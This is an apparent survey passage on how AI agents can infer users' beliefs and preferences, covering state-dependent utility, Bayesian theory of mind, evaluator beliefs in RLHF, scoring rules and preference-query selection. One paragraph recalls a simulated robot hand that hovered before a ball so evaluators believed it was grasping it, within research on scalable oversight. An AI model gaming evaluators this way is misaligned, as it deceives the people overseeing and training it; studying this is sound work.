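Both users plant crop A, and an observer cannot tell them apart by watching how they respond to news. Suppose both hear a drought forecast that is six times as likely before a dry season as before a wet one. User 1's probability of rain falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and user 2's from 0.5 to about 0.14. Crop B is now worth 1.5 times as much as crop A to each user, so both switch. Any other evidence also changes the ratio of the two crops' values by the same factor for both users, as long as they agree on how likely that evidence is in each kind of season.

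Now suppose the robot has better information and knows that the chance of rain is 0.3. If it uses this number instead of the user's own belief, the best crop depends on which hypothesis is true. For user 1, B is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and A is worth 0.15. For user 2, A is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and B is worth 0.14.

An agent that starts from the user's beliefs and updates them, rather than replacing them, can confuse the two users without harm. Subjective regret depends only on the total reward the user expects from each policy, and these two users expect the same reward from every policy, including those that wait for a forecast. Evidence strong enough to lower user 1's probability of rain from 0.8 to 0.3 would lower user 2's from 0.5 to about 0.1, and user 2 would then prefer B as well.

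There is an exception when both users trust the robot enough to accept its figure of 0.3. They would then react differently to hearing it, so even an agent that follows their beliefs would need to know which user it has.

The agent can tell the two users apart with one belief query, "How likely is rain?" Asking "What reward do you expect from planting A?" would not work, because both users would answer 0.4.

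### Why choices leave beliefs open

The crop example illustrates a general problem in decision theory. In 1954 Leonard Savage described choices under uncertainty as choices between *acts*, where an act gives some payoff in each possible state of the world. He proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if they were maximising

Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, p(s) is the probability of s, f(s) is the payoff of act f in that state, and u is the value of the payoff. The theorem seems to recover both p and u from choices alone.

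*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that it does not. If every state s has a probability p(s) above zero, we can replace these with any other probabilities q(s) above zero, provided we also change the value of a payoff x in state s from u(x) to (p(s)/q(s))u(x). In the expected value of an act, q(s) cancels and leaves Savage's sum unchanged, so the person makes the same choices. For example, replacing user 1's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.5 and 0.5 changes the harvest values from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, and these new probabilities and values are user 2's.

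Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that a payoff is worth the same in every state, and no choice between acts can test that assumption. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler gave axioms that let values depend on events. The probabilities are then no longer unique, and Karni and Schmeidler needed a separate economic argument to select one set of probabilities.

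Offering bets for money does not avoid the difficulty. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a cash prize if their country's currency is strong next year and winning the same prize if it is weak. If the prize is worth the same to them either way, they must think the two outcomes equally likely. If it buys twice as much when the currency is strong, they must give that outcome a probability of 1/3. Offering to sell users information doesn't help either, because a perfect forecast would raise the expected value of the field from 0.4 to 0.5 for both users in the crop example, and they would pay the same for it.

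One solution is to study people who can influence the outcome. Baccelli shows that if a person can shift the probabilities in enough independent ways, their choices can reveal their beliefs, given some further assumptions. Choices can also reveal the beliefs of some people who consider several probabilities and judge each act by the worst of them. But if someone maximises expected value and cannot affect the weather, their choices still do not reveal their beliefs. The obvious remedy is to ask people what they believe, but economists in the "revealed preference" tradition reject this on principle because they accept only choices as data.

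In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argued that they should drop this restriction. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considered two kinds of proposer, one who wants only money and one who cares equally about both players' payoffs, and three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six combinations lead to an even split. A proposer who wants only money offers half if they think smaller offers are too likely to be rejected.

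Researchers usually avoided the ambiguity by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski found this implausible, because students deciding whether to go to college would have to know the financial returns to education, which labour economists themselves dispute. Also, if students ignore their own ability when they form expectations, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings. Manski proposed asking people for probabilities instead. Surveys had increasingly done this since the early 1990s, on subjects such as job loss, future income and crime.

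Economists need to separate beliefs from preferences for the same reason as the robot that knows the chance of rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest car taxes, then used them to predict the effects of lower taxes. This kind of forecast changes the buyers' circumstances but holds their preferences fixed, so it goes wrong if the estimate has treated mistaken beliefs as preferences.

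### Inferring both from behaviour

People guess each other's beliefs and desires from their actions. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this skill in 2011 and called it *Bayesian theory of mind*. In their example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. An observer concludes that the student wanted a third kind of food and thought it might be behind the building.

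The observer applies Bayes' rule to pairs, each made up of a goal and a history of beliefs. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the probability of a pair is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance that someone with that goal and those beliefs would take each observed action. Inferring the goal helps the observer infer the beliefs, and vice versa. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test for AI systems, includes cases where a person passes a container without going back to check it, which suggests that they do not think the object they want is inside.

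This works despite Savage's problem because the observer assumes that the student's taste for Mexican food does not depend on where the truck has parked. Without that assumption, the student could equally well have thought the truck was almost certainly elsewhere, but made the walk because they would have valued finding it behind the building enormously. The assumption is sensible for lunch but not for the harvests, because rain can affect how much a user needs a particular crop.

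Another approach is to fix the values and infer only the beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had people perform tasks with known goals, then looked for beliefs about what each action does under which their behaviour would be nearly optimal. One task is not enough, because any behaviour would be optimal for a user who believed that every action leads straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule out this explanation, since the same beliefs must account for behaviour in all of them.

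In one test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. A program inferred the beliefs about the game's physics that best explained their play, and these corresponded to a slower version of the game. For each keypress, the program then worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the action that would take it there in the real one. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less.

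The method can in principle learn the goals too, but Reddy and colleagues report that this usually makes the right beliefs too difficult to find. In a simulated grid world, a variant that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than their two-stage method. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, and examines which future actions are compatible with the remaining uncertainty.

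### An argument that behaviour can never be enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalizes the problem by describing a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p, the *planner*, is whatever turns those rewards into a policy, including false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. The learner sees the whole policy and has to infer both p and R.

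Any reward function fits the policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function. Whatever the agent then does, its regret under at least one of these reward functions is at least half the maximum possible.

The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

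- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to take exactly the actions they take.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the worst thing by their own standards.

Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy. A program that generates the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three pairs, so none can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Similarly, if a sensible pair (p, R) explains the behaviour, we can explain it about as simply by assuming a person with the opposite values who consistently acts against them.

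The proof covers programming languages in which operations such as negation are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is *more* complicated than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of human irrationality would need a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

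They still see grounds for hope despite this result. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. Designers could build these assumptions into an agent.

Another reply is that the problem is this particular measure of simplicity. The criterion in Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation already rules out the explanation that the user merely values doing whatever they do. It also seems to rule out the other two explanations, because under either one, simple policies would serve the user at least as well as the user's own policy. If the user wants nothing, every policy does equally well, and if they want the opposite of what they do, almost any policy does better. But this criterion assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann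 say can't be learned from observation.

Answering a question is also behaviour, so the argument still formally applies when an agent asks questions. The answer "0.8" could also come from a planner that utters numbers without believing them. A dialogic agent therefore has to assume that a user who accepts the annotation and gives an answer is reporting a belief. This is much weaker than assuming that the user behaves near-optimally, and people assume it whenever they ask each other questions.

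### Evaluators who misjudge what they see

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train chatbots, people rate or compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and the system learns a reward function from their judgements. The examples often show only part of the behaviour, so the judgements depend on what people believe about the rest.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. An evaluator who wrongly believes the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge may prefer a clip in which the robot goes left, away from the treasure. If the learner assumes the evaluator knows the layout, it will conclude that the left edge is valuable in itself.

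They explain each choice by the rewards within the clip and a separate number V for the state in which the clip ends. V represents the reward the evaluator expects to follow, so the evaluator's mistakes about the layout affect V and not the rewards. They proved that if evaluators judge a clip by the future they imagine after it, any rewards and V that fit every comparison will give the right reward function. The theorem assumes that where a clip ends doesn't affect how the evaluator imagines the distant future, which excludes evaluators who think the robot could fall into a trap.

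Evaluators can also be wrong about what has already happened. In a 2017 case, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people approved because it appeared to be holding it. Lang and Forré (2025) propose in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a learner should treat feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believes they saw. They represent behaviour as a list of features and the evaluator's values as a weight for each feature. If the learner knows which features the evaluator believes are present, each judgement provides an equation for the weights.

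Suppose a working program is worth 1 and a security hole subtracts 5. An evaluator who misses the hole in a program scores it 1, and an ordinary learner concludes that holes do not matter. A learner that knows the evaluator missed the hole does not conclude this. If the evaluator notices a hole in a simpler program and scores it −4, this learner can infer the penalty of 5 and apply it to the first program. If the evaluator never notices a hole in any program, the learner cannot infer the penalty from their feedback. Lang and Forré characterise the ambiguity that remains in general and when it disappears. Their result relies on a model of the evaluator's beliefs. One way to get this model is through belief queries, in which the agent asks how likely the evaluator thinks it is that the program has a hole.

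A third kind of belief is about what the AI can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. They model evaluators as judging an action by what would happen if the AI then behaved as well as the evaluators expect it to.

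Let δ be the evaluator's error about the value of one action in one state, measured against the belief that would produce the best trained policy. Dandekar and colleagues proved that, if the feedback is noiseless and training follows it exactly, this error reduces the trained policy's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.2 reduces total reward by at most 2.

The idea was tested with simulated evaluators in a grid world with cliffs. For an AI that always moved as intended, evaluators who knew this produced an average total reward of 7.92, while evaluators who thought 30 per cent of its moves would be random produced 1.71. When 30 per cent of the AI's moves were random, evaluators who knew this did slightly better than those who thought it always moved as intended, at −3.70 against −4.07. But when 10 per cent of its moves were random, the evaluators who knew this did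 worse, at 1.47 against 3.11.

They also ran an experiment and analysed responses from 138 participants who compared pairs of driving videos. Some first watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and others saw no video beforehand. Those who saw the crash were more likely to prefer cautious driving than those who saw the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video. Answers to a comparison query can therefore reflect the user's opinion of the agent as well as their values. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative examples of what the AI can currently do.

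### Giving people a reason to answer truthfully

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of rewarding forecasts so that people expect to do best by stating what they really believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. If the user reports a probability q of rain, they pay a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. If they really believe the probability is p, they expect to pay

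p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when q = p. User 1, who believes the probability of rain is 0.8, expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.8, 0.20 for reporting 1 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. If the rule instead gave a reward of q for rain and 1 − q for no rain, it would encourage exaggeration, and user 1 would do best by reporting 1.

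Similar rules work for some other summaries of a belief. A penalty equal to the squared error makes people report the mean of an uncertain quantity, and a penalty equal to the size of the error makes them report the median. No rule works for the variance on its own. Suppose one person is certain that a quantity is 0 and another is certain that it is 1. Both should report a variance of 0, so the rule must make that report best under either belief. A third person thinks the two values are equally likely. Their expected score for any report is the average of the other two people's, so they also do best by reporting 0, although their variance is 1/4. The agent can still calculate the variance by asking for the mean of the quantity and the mean of its square.

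The reduced game avoids this problem because the agent asks for expected values. It can also use the answers to calculate a conditional probability, by dividing the probability that two events both happen by the probability of the event being conditioned on.

Scoring rules do not escape Savage's problem, however. Suppose the robot pays the penalties in something that is worth w₁ per unit to the user if it rains and w₂ if it is dry. The best report is then

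q = pw₁ / (pw₁ + (1 − p)w₂).

User 1 values the two harvests equally, believes the first state has probability 0.8, and reports 0.8. User 2 believes the two states are equally likely, but a unit of payment is worth 0.8 to them in the first state and 0.2 in the second, in line with how they value the harvests. User 2 therefore reports 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), which is also 0.8. The rule recovers the true belief only if the payment is worth the same in both states, so in this respect a sincere answer can be more informative than a paid one.

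A dialogic agent wouldn't normally pay its user, but the user cares what the agent does next. If the agent chooses the best action according to the user's stated beliefs and values, the user cannot expect to gain by lying. The incentive to be honest may be weak, though, since user 1 gets crop A whether they report a 60 or a 90 per cent chance of rain. An agent that replaces the user's beliefs with its own can make lying attractive. If it insists that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, user 1 expects it to plant the wrong crop, and can get A by pretending to have user 2's values.

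### How accurate stated probabilities are

A person's forecasts are *well calibrated* if, for example, events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American weather forecasters, who had years of practice and prompt feedback, met this standard closely when predicting rain. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed laboratory studies up to 1980 and found that people were typically overconfident on difficult general-knowledge questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones.

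Survey answers about people's own lives are informative. Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry found that older Americans' estimates of their chances of surviving to a given age were close to official life tables on average, and that people who died in the next few years had given lower estimates than those who survived. But many people answer "50 per cent" when they mean they don't know. Manski suggested letting people give a range of probabilities when they are unsure. A later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, covers work by researchers who question whether people have probabilistic expectations.

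Calibration is only an indirect test of whether users report their beliefs accurately, which is what a dialogic agent needs. Suppose a user repeatedly says there is an 80 per cent chance of rain, and it rains half the time. If the user believes 80 per cent, the report is accurate and an agent that acts on it has low subjective regret. If the user believes 50 per cent but expresses it badly, the agent will make poor decisions by the user's own standards. Calibration is the same in both cases. Rounding is a particular danger because a user who says "100 per cent" may mean 97, and no evidence can revise a probability of 100 per cent.

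### Asking about the agent's own actions

Many of the agent's most important questions are about its own actions, and these are easy to misinterpret. Suppose user 1 thinks the robot will check a good long-range forecast before planting, and so would take a decision to plant B as a sign of drought. They expect the robot to plant B with a probability of about 0.12. If it plants B, they give drought a probability of 0.95. If it plants A, they give rain a probability of 0.9. Overall, their probability of rain is still 0.8.

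The robot now asks what reward the user expects if it plants each crop. The user truthfully answers 0.475 for B and 0.45 for A, assuming the robot has seen a forecast. If it hasn't, these answers will still lead it to plant B, which is worth 0.1 by the user's own beliefs about the weather, instead of A, which is worth 0.4.

A related difficulty arises when the user is certain that the agent will never take a particular action, because the probability of rain *given* that action is then undefined.

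Kosoy deals with both difficulties by treating the agent's policy as the user's own choice. The question becomes, "If you had programmed me to plant B whatever I learned, what reward would you expect?" The user learns nothing about the weather from their own choice of program, so the answer is 0.1. The question makes sense even for a program that the user would never choose. It also specifies everything the agent will do later, so the user does not have to guess how competently the agent will act.

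The agent then has to turn these beliefs into a model it can use while choosing its actions one at a time. Kosoy does this with *incomplete models*, in which the agent judges a policy by its worst case over a set of possible environments. The construction imagines an adversary called Murphy:

1. At the start, Murphy guesses the agent's policy.
2. The environment then behaves as the user would expect under the guessed policy.
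3. If the agent ever departs from the guess, it immediately enters "Nirvana", a state with the highest possible reward for ever.

Murphy tries to make the agent do badly, and a wrong guess defeats that aim by triggering Nirvana. Murphy should therefore guess correctly, which should make each policy worth exactly what the user expects from it. Randomized policies need a more elaborate version with statistical tests, because a single action may not show that the guess was wrong. The agent also inherits the user's point of view, so if users think of themselves as choosing the program before some event, the agent reasons as if from before that event.

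One reader found Nirvana distasteful, comparing it to a proof by contradiction, and suspected the same results were possible without it. Kosoy was not sure she liked it either, but thought it was not that bad and would be interested in an alternative.

The agent could explain what its questions about actions mean and let the user do the translation, or the formal language could refer directly to the user's choice of program and leave the agent to translate the answers. The reduced game needs neither, because each world already lists a reward for every action. A real user might still interpret "if I plant B" as "if I turn out to have a reason to plant B", and the annotation is meant to rule out that reading.

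## Asking for comparisons, and what an answer is worth

A belief query asks for a number, which people may find hard to give. In many tasks, such as moving a robot arm with many joints, people also can't easily demonstrate what they want or say how much reward an action deserves. The learner in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) therefore generates two ways of driving a car and asks which the user prefers.

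A comparison query like this can also reveal wishes that behaviour hides. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. But a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, so it matters a great deal which two the agent shows.

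### From a choice to a revised belief

Preference querying is a loop:

1. The agent holds a probability for each hypothesis about the user's reward function.
2. It picks two options, A and B, and shows them to the user.
3. The user chooses one, perhaps by mistake.
4. The agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and returns to step 2.

In robotics, the hypotheses usually have the form R = ω·Φ, where Φ lists measurable features of the robot's behaviour, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, and ω gives the weight the user attaches to each. The agent knows Φ and has to learn ω.

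Step 4 needs a *likelihood*, the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(user chooses A) = e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each, and the formula is called a softmax. Like α in Ramachandran and Amir's model, β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. A user nearly always picks the better of two options when their rewards are far apart, and picks each half the time when the rewards are equal.

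Suppose the robot has one bed to fill and can plant roses, vegetables or grass. The first hypothesis, which has probability 0.6, is that the user values roses at 1 and vegetables at 0. The second, which has probability 0.4, reverses those values. Grass is worth 0.7 under both. If β is 1.39, the user picks the better of roses and vegetables 80 per cent of the time. An answer of "roses" then raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.6 to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86.

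Some users would rather say that they can't decide. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, add an "About Equal" answer and a number δ for the smallest difference the user can perceive. With β = 1 and δ = 1, the user gives this answer 46 per cent of the time when the options are equally good, and 10 per cent of the time when their rewards differ by 3. An "About Equal" answer therefore favours hypotheses under which the rewards are close.

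### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by *volume removal*. When an answer arrives, the agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under it. Before the agent rescales them, the weights add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The agent asks the question with the largest expected shortfall. In a driving simulation, this method found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose questions actively or did not generate their own questions. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs and ran a study with real users.

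For two options, if the agent expects the user to choose A with probability p, the expected volume removed is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

This is largest when p is one half, so the rule favors the question whose answer the agent can least predict. As in the jail example, that works badly when an answer is unpredictable only because the user is choosing at random. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score, even though its answer teaches the agent nothing. They think volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on another one first.

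The same fault appears when the options differ only slightly. Suppose a robot's estimate of the user's preferred speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, it might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect judge's answer would halve the range, but a real user can't tell the two speeds apart.

Expected information gain, which Bajgar and colleagues used to choose demonstrations, corrects this by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the user's mistakes. For roses against vegetables, the agent's uncertainty about the answer is 0.99 bits, of which 0.72 come from the user's mistakes, so the gain is 0.27 bits. For two identical beds of roses, both figures are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict but the user can give with confidence.

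Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on simulated users with 100 randomly chosen reward functions. The tasks were controlling a simple mathematical system, driving, tossing objects into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. Learning was faster with information gain in all four.

They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, in random order. In every task, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward function learned from those questions (p < 0.05). The groups were small, but the flaw in volume removal is proved mathematically and does not depend on these results.

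In the model, a question is hard only when the two options have similar rewards. People may also struggle when the options differ in many ways at once, and selecting questions by information gain does not avoid these cases unless the model of the user includes that difficulty.

### When an answer changes the decision

Information gain measures how much the agent learns, whether or not it can use what it learns. The *value of information* of a question q counts only improvements in the agent's decision:

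VOI(q) = Σ P(k) max E(r(a) | k) − max E(r(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers k, P(k) is the probability of answer k, and each maximum is over actions a.

Without asking, the robot plants grass and gets 0.7, since it expects only 0.6 from roses and 0.4 from vegetables. An always correct answer to "roses or vegetables?" would let it get 1, so that answer is worth 0.3. If the answer is 80 per cent reliable, "roses" raises the expected reward from roses to 0.86, and "vegetables" raises the expected reward from vegetables to 0.73. Both beat grass, so the robot plants what the user chose and is right 80 per cent of the time, which makes the answer worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

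Now suppose grass is worth 0.9. The robot will plant grass after either answer, because neither 0.86 nor 0.73 is enough to change its choice. The question is therefore worth nothing, even though it still provides 0.27 bits of information. The user would have to be right more than 86 per cent of the time for a single answer to matter.

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Value if grass is worth 0.7 | Value if grass is worth 0.9 |
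|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roses, or identical roses? | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roses or vegetables? (80 per cent reliable) | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Roses or vegetables? (perfectly reliable) | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Volume removal puts the three questions in exactly the wrong order.

The formula values only one question at a time, so an agent that uses it can stop asking too soon. Suppose grass is worth 0.9 and the robot can ask twice, with the user's mistakes independent of each other. Two answers of "roses" raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.96, and two of "vegetables" raise that of the second to 0.91. Either result justifies giving up the grass, and the pair of questions is worth 0.028, but the agent would never ask the first. In practice mistakes may not be independent, since a user who misjudges a question once may well misjudge it again.

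Asking also takes the user's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information gain of each question and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Their proof that this is the best time to stop compares only lists of questions fixed in advance. An agent that chooses its second question after hearing the first answer can sometimes do better by continuing. For example, asking which bed the user cares about might have a penalty slightly larger than its information gain, yet make a quick and very informative question possible. Someone also has to decide how many minutes of the user's time a bit of information is worth. Value of information avoids this conversion if the penalty is in the same units as the reward.

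In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) use value of information to decide when to ask as well as what to ask. Their agent first practises driving under many preferences about lanes, speed and following distance. It then chooses among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, and asks the user to compare two of them only when the value of an answer exceeds a threshold. With a simulated user, it scored higher and asked fewer questions than an agent that asked at random moments or one that asked when it was most uncertain.

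Myers and colleagues make two approximations to keep the calculation fast. The agent assumes that it will ask no more questions, which leads it to underestimate how well it will do later. It also evaluates each action as if it will know the user's preferences from the next step on, which leads it to overestimate this. They argue that the two errors partly cancel, and their experiments are consistent with this.

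### Preparing for decisions in new environments

The value of information depends on the decision the agent faces. An agent that will later work somewhere else needs to ask questions that prepare it for decisions it hasn't faced yet.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward function for an agent that books flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the penalties for price and stopovers until the agent picks the best flight on offer, a $7 non-stop. None of the agent's mistakes along the way involved an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the agent later books one.

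Alice's finished reward function shows only which flight was best on that occasion. In Active Inverse Reward Design, the agent therefore asks her to compare deliberately incomplete reward functions. It might offer two that ignore stopovers, one leading it to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but if she chooses the second reward function, the agent learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

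The likelihood is again a softmax. Alice chooses a reward function w with probability proportional to exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour that w produces), so she can answer by looking at the behaviour without interpreting the weights. Small questions are useful because together they can reveal the whole ranking. With three candidate reward functions, asking for the best has three possible answers, while a series of paired comparisons can distinguish all six orderings.

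Mindermann and colleagues tested the agent with simulated users. It either chose among 100 flights with 20 features each or walked around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They then measured its regret in 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, asking small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than repeatedly asking for the best of all the candidates. Choosing questions by information gain lowered regret much further.

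One result bears on the realizability assumption in Kosoy's bound. Some of the simulated users had reward functions with interactions between features, which no weighted sum can express. The agent could learn these even though every question offered only weighted sums, as long as its hypotheses included interactions. When its hypotheses were all weighted sums, it became confident but performed badly, even with good questions.

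Mindermann and colleagues also designed *feature queries*, in which the user sets the weights of one or a few features while the others stay fixed. The user doesn't have to compare options that differ in many ways, but does have to give numbers, as in belief queries. Tests with simulated users can't show whether real designers would find feature queries easier. None of these questions can reveal the weight of a feature that never occurs in the training environment.

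Another weakness of information gain, when the agent is preparing for new environments, is that it gives equal credit for learning any parameter, including those that hardly affect behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning the reward function only as far as it affects behaviour. The designer picks a measure f of how similar the behaviour produced by two reward functions is, for example how often they predict the same choices in the environment where the agent will work. The agent then asks the question that it expects will make two reward functions drawn at random from its updated beliefs most similar, on average, by that measure. Once all the likely reward functions produce the same behaviour, further questions are pointless, even if the parameters remain uncertain.

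They tested this on simulated users in three cases where the agent learns in one setting and works in another:

- In an artificial problem, there were 15 features, and ten of them had a different distribution in the second setting.
- A robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about one model of arm, and then had to use another model.
- A program learned a user's standards of good writing by asking about comments from a Reddit forum on pets' health, and then judged comments from a forum on philosophy.

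The new rule did better than information gain in all three tests, by up to 85 per cent. In the writing test, though, the variant designed for one measure of similarity scored worse on that measure than a variant designed for another. Ellis and colleagues suggest that choosing questions one at a time may be the cause. They also report that choosing them this way has no known guarantee when the agent uses information gain, although the 2019 paper stated one.

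### The best options to offer are the best to ask about

An agent can offer the user a short list to pick from instead of deciding for them. The list is then both a recommendation and a question, since the agent can learn about the user's preferences from the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that in many cases the same list is best for both purposes.

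The best list doesn't always contain the best individual items. One of their examples has four laptops and two equally likely kinds of buyer, those who care only about speed and those who care only about battery life. Two of the laptops are moderately good in both respects and have the highest individual expected values, 0.55 each, but offering them together gives an expected value of only 0.6. The other two are each excellent in one respect and poor in the other. Offering those together gives 1.0, because both kinds of buyer find what they want.

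To see why the two purposes coincide, suppose users always choose correctly. For a list S, let rec(S) be the expected reward if the user picks an item from S and receives it. Let ask(S) be the expected reward if the user picks an item from S and the agent then takes whichever action looks best given that choice.

- ask(S) is at least rec(S), because the agent could simply provide the item the user picked.
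- Let T(S) be the list of actions the agent would take after each possible answer to S. Then rec(T(S)) is at least ask(S), because users who choose directly from T(S) do at least as well as users whose answers about S make the choice for them.
- Let S∗ be the list with the highest rec. For any other list S of the same size, ask(S∗) ≥ rec(S∗) ≥ rec(T(S)) ≥ ask(S), so no other list is a better question.

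*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows that how far this result holds when users make mistakes depends on the form of the mistakes. If the user picks each wrong item with the same small probability, the result holds for lists of *at most* a given size, because a shorter list is sometimes better. In the garden example, if grass is worth 0.9 and users are wrong 20 per cent of the time, the best list is grass alone. Adding roses lowers the list's value to 0.876, because users sometimes pick the wrong plant. No question is worth asking either, so the two purposes still coincide.

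Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best pair to recommend may not be the best pair to ask about, but asking about it loses at most 0.28/β in value. In one example with β = 1, the two pairs shared no items, but their values differed by only 0.015.

The theorem covers a single question before a single decision. Under the same assumption, that users choose correctly, the agent never needs to ask about an option it can't provide. But an agent preparing for new environments may need to ask about such options, as Alice's incomplete reward functions show.

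The result also saves computation. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that finding the best question among 506 products took two weeks by calculating the value of information directly, and two days by looking for the best list to recommend. A quicker method, which starts with any list S and repeatedly replaces it with T(S) until nothing changes, took 0.05 seconds. It may stop at a list that is not the best, but it came close in the paper's experiments.

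### The same calculation for belief queries

The value-of-information formula applies unchanged to belief queries. It uses the probability of each answer under each hypothesis and the expected reward of each action, so the answers can be either choices or numbers. In the reduced game, silence after a bad query counts as another possible answer, and the risk of an ugly query lowers the value of asking, as in the earlier choice between watering and waiting.

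An exact numerical answer can be far more useful than a choice between two options. Suppose there are ten equally likely hypotheses and ten actions, and each action is worth 1 under its own hypothesis and 0 under the others. Acting without asking anything earns 0.1 on average. Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem implies that no comparison of two actions can raise this above 0.2, the value of letting the user choose from the best pair. One belief query with a different answer under each hypothesis raises it to 1. A belief query can also replace a comparison, because the expected value of r(A) − r(B) shows which option the user prefers and by how much.

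The softmax likelihood used for choices doesn't carry over to numerical answers. It gives the probability that a user picks an option, but not how likely a user who believes 0.73 is to report 70, 73 or 75 per cent. The agent needs a separate model of how people turn beliefs into numbers. Suppose a user is equally likely to believe that the chance of rain is 0.5 or 0.8. Whichever they believe, they say "50 per cent" three times in ten to avoid thinking about the question, and otherwise answer accurately. After hearing "50 per cent", the agent should give the first hypothesis a probability of 1/1.3, or about 0.77. If it takes every number literally, it will give the second hypothesis a probability of zero, which no later answer can raise.

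### Recovering probabilities from comparisons

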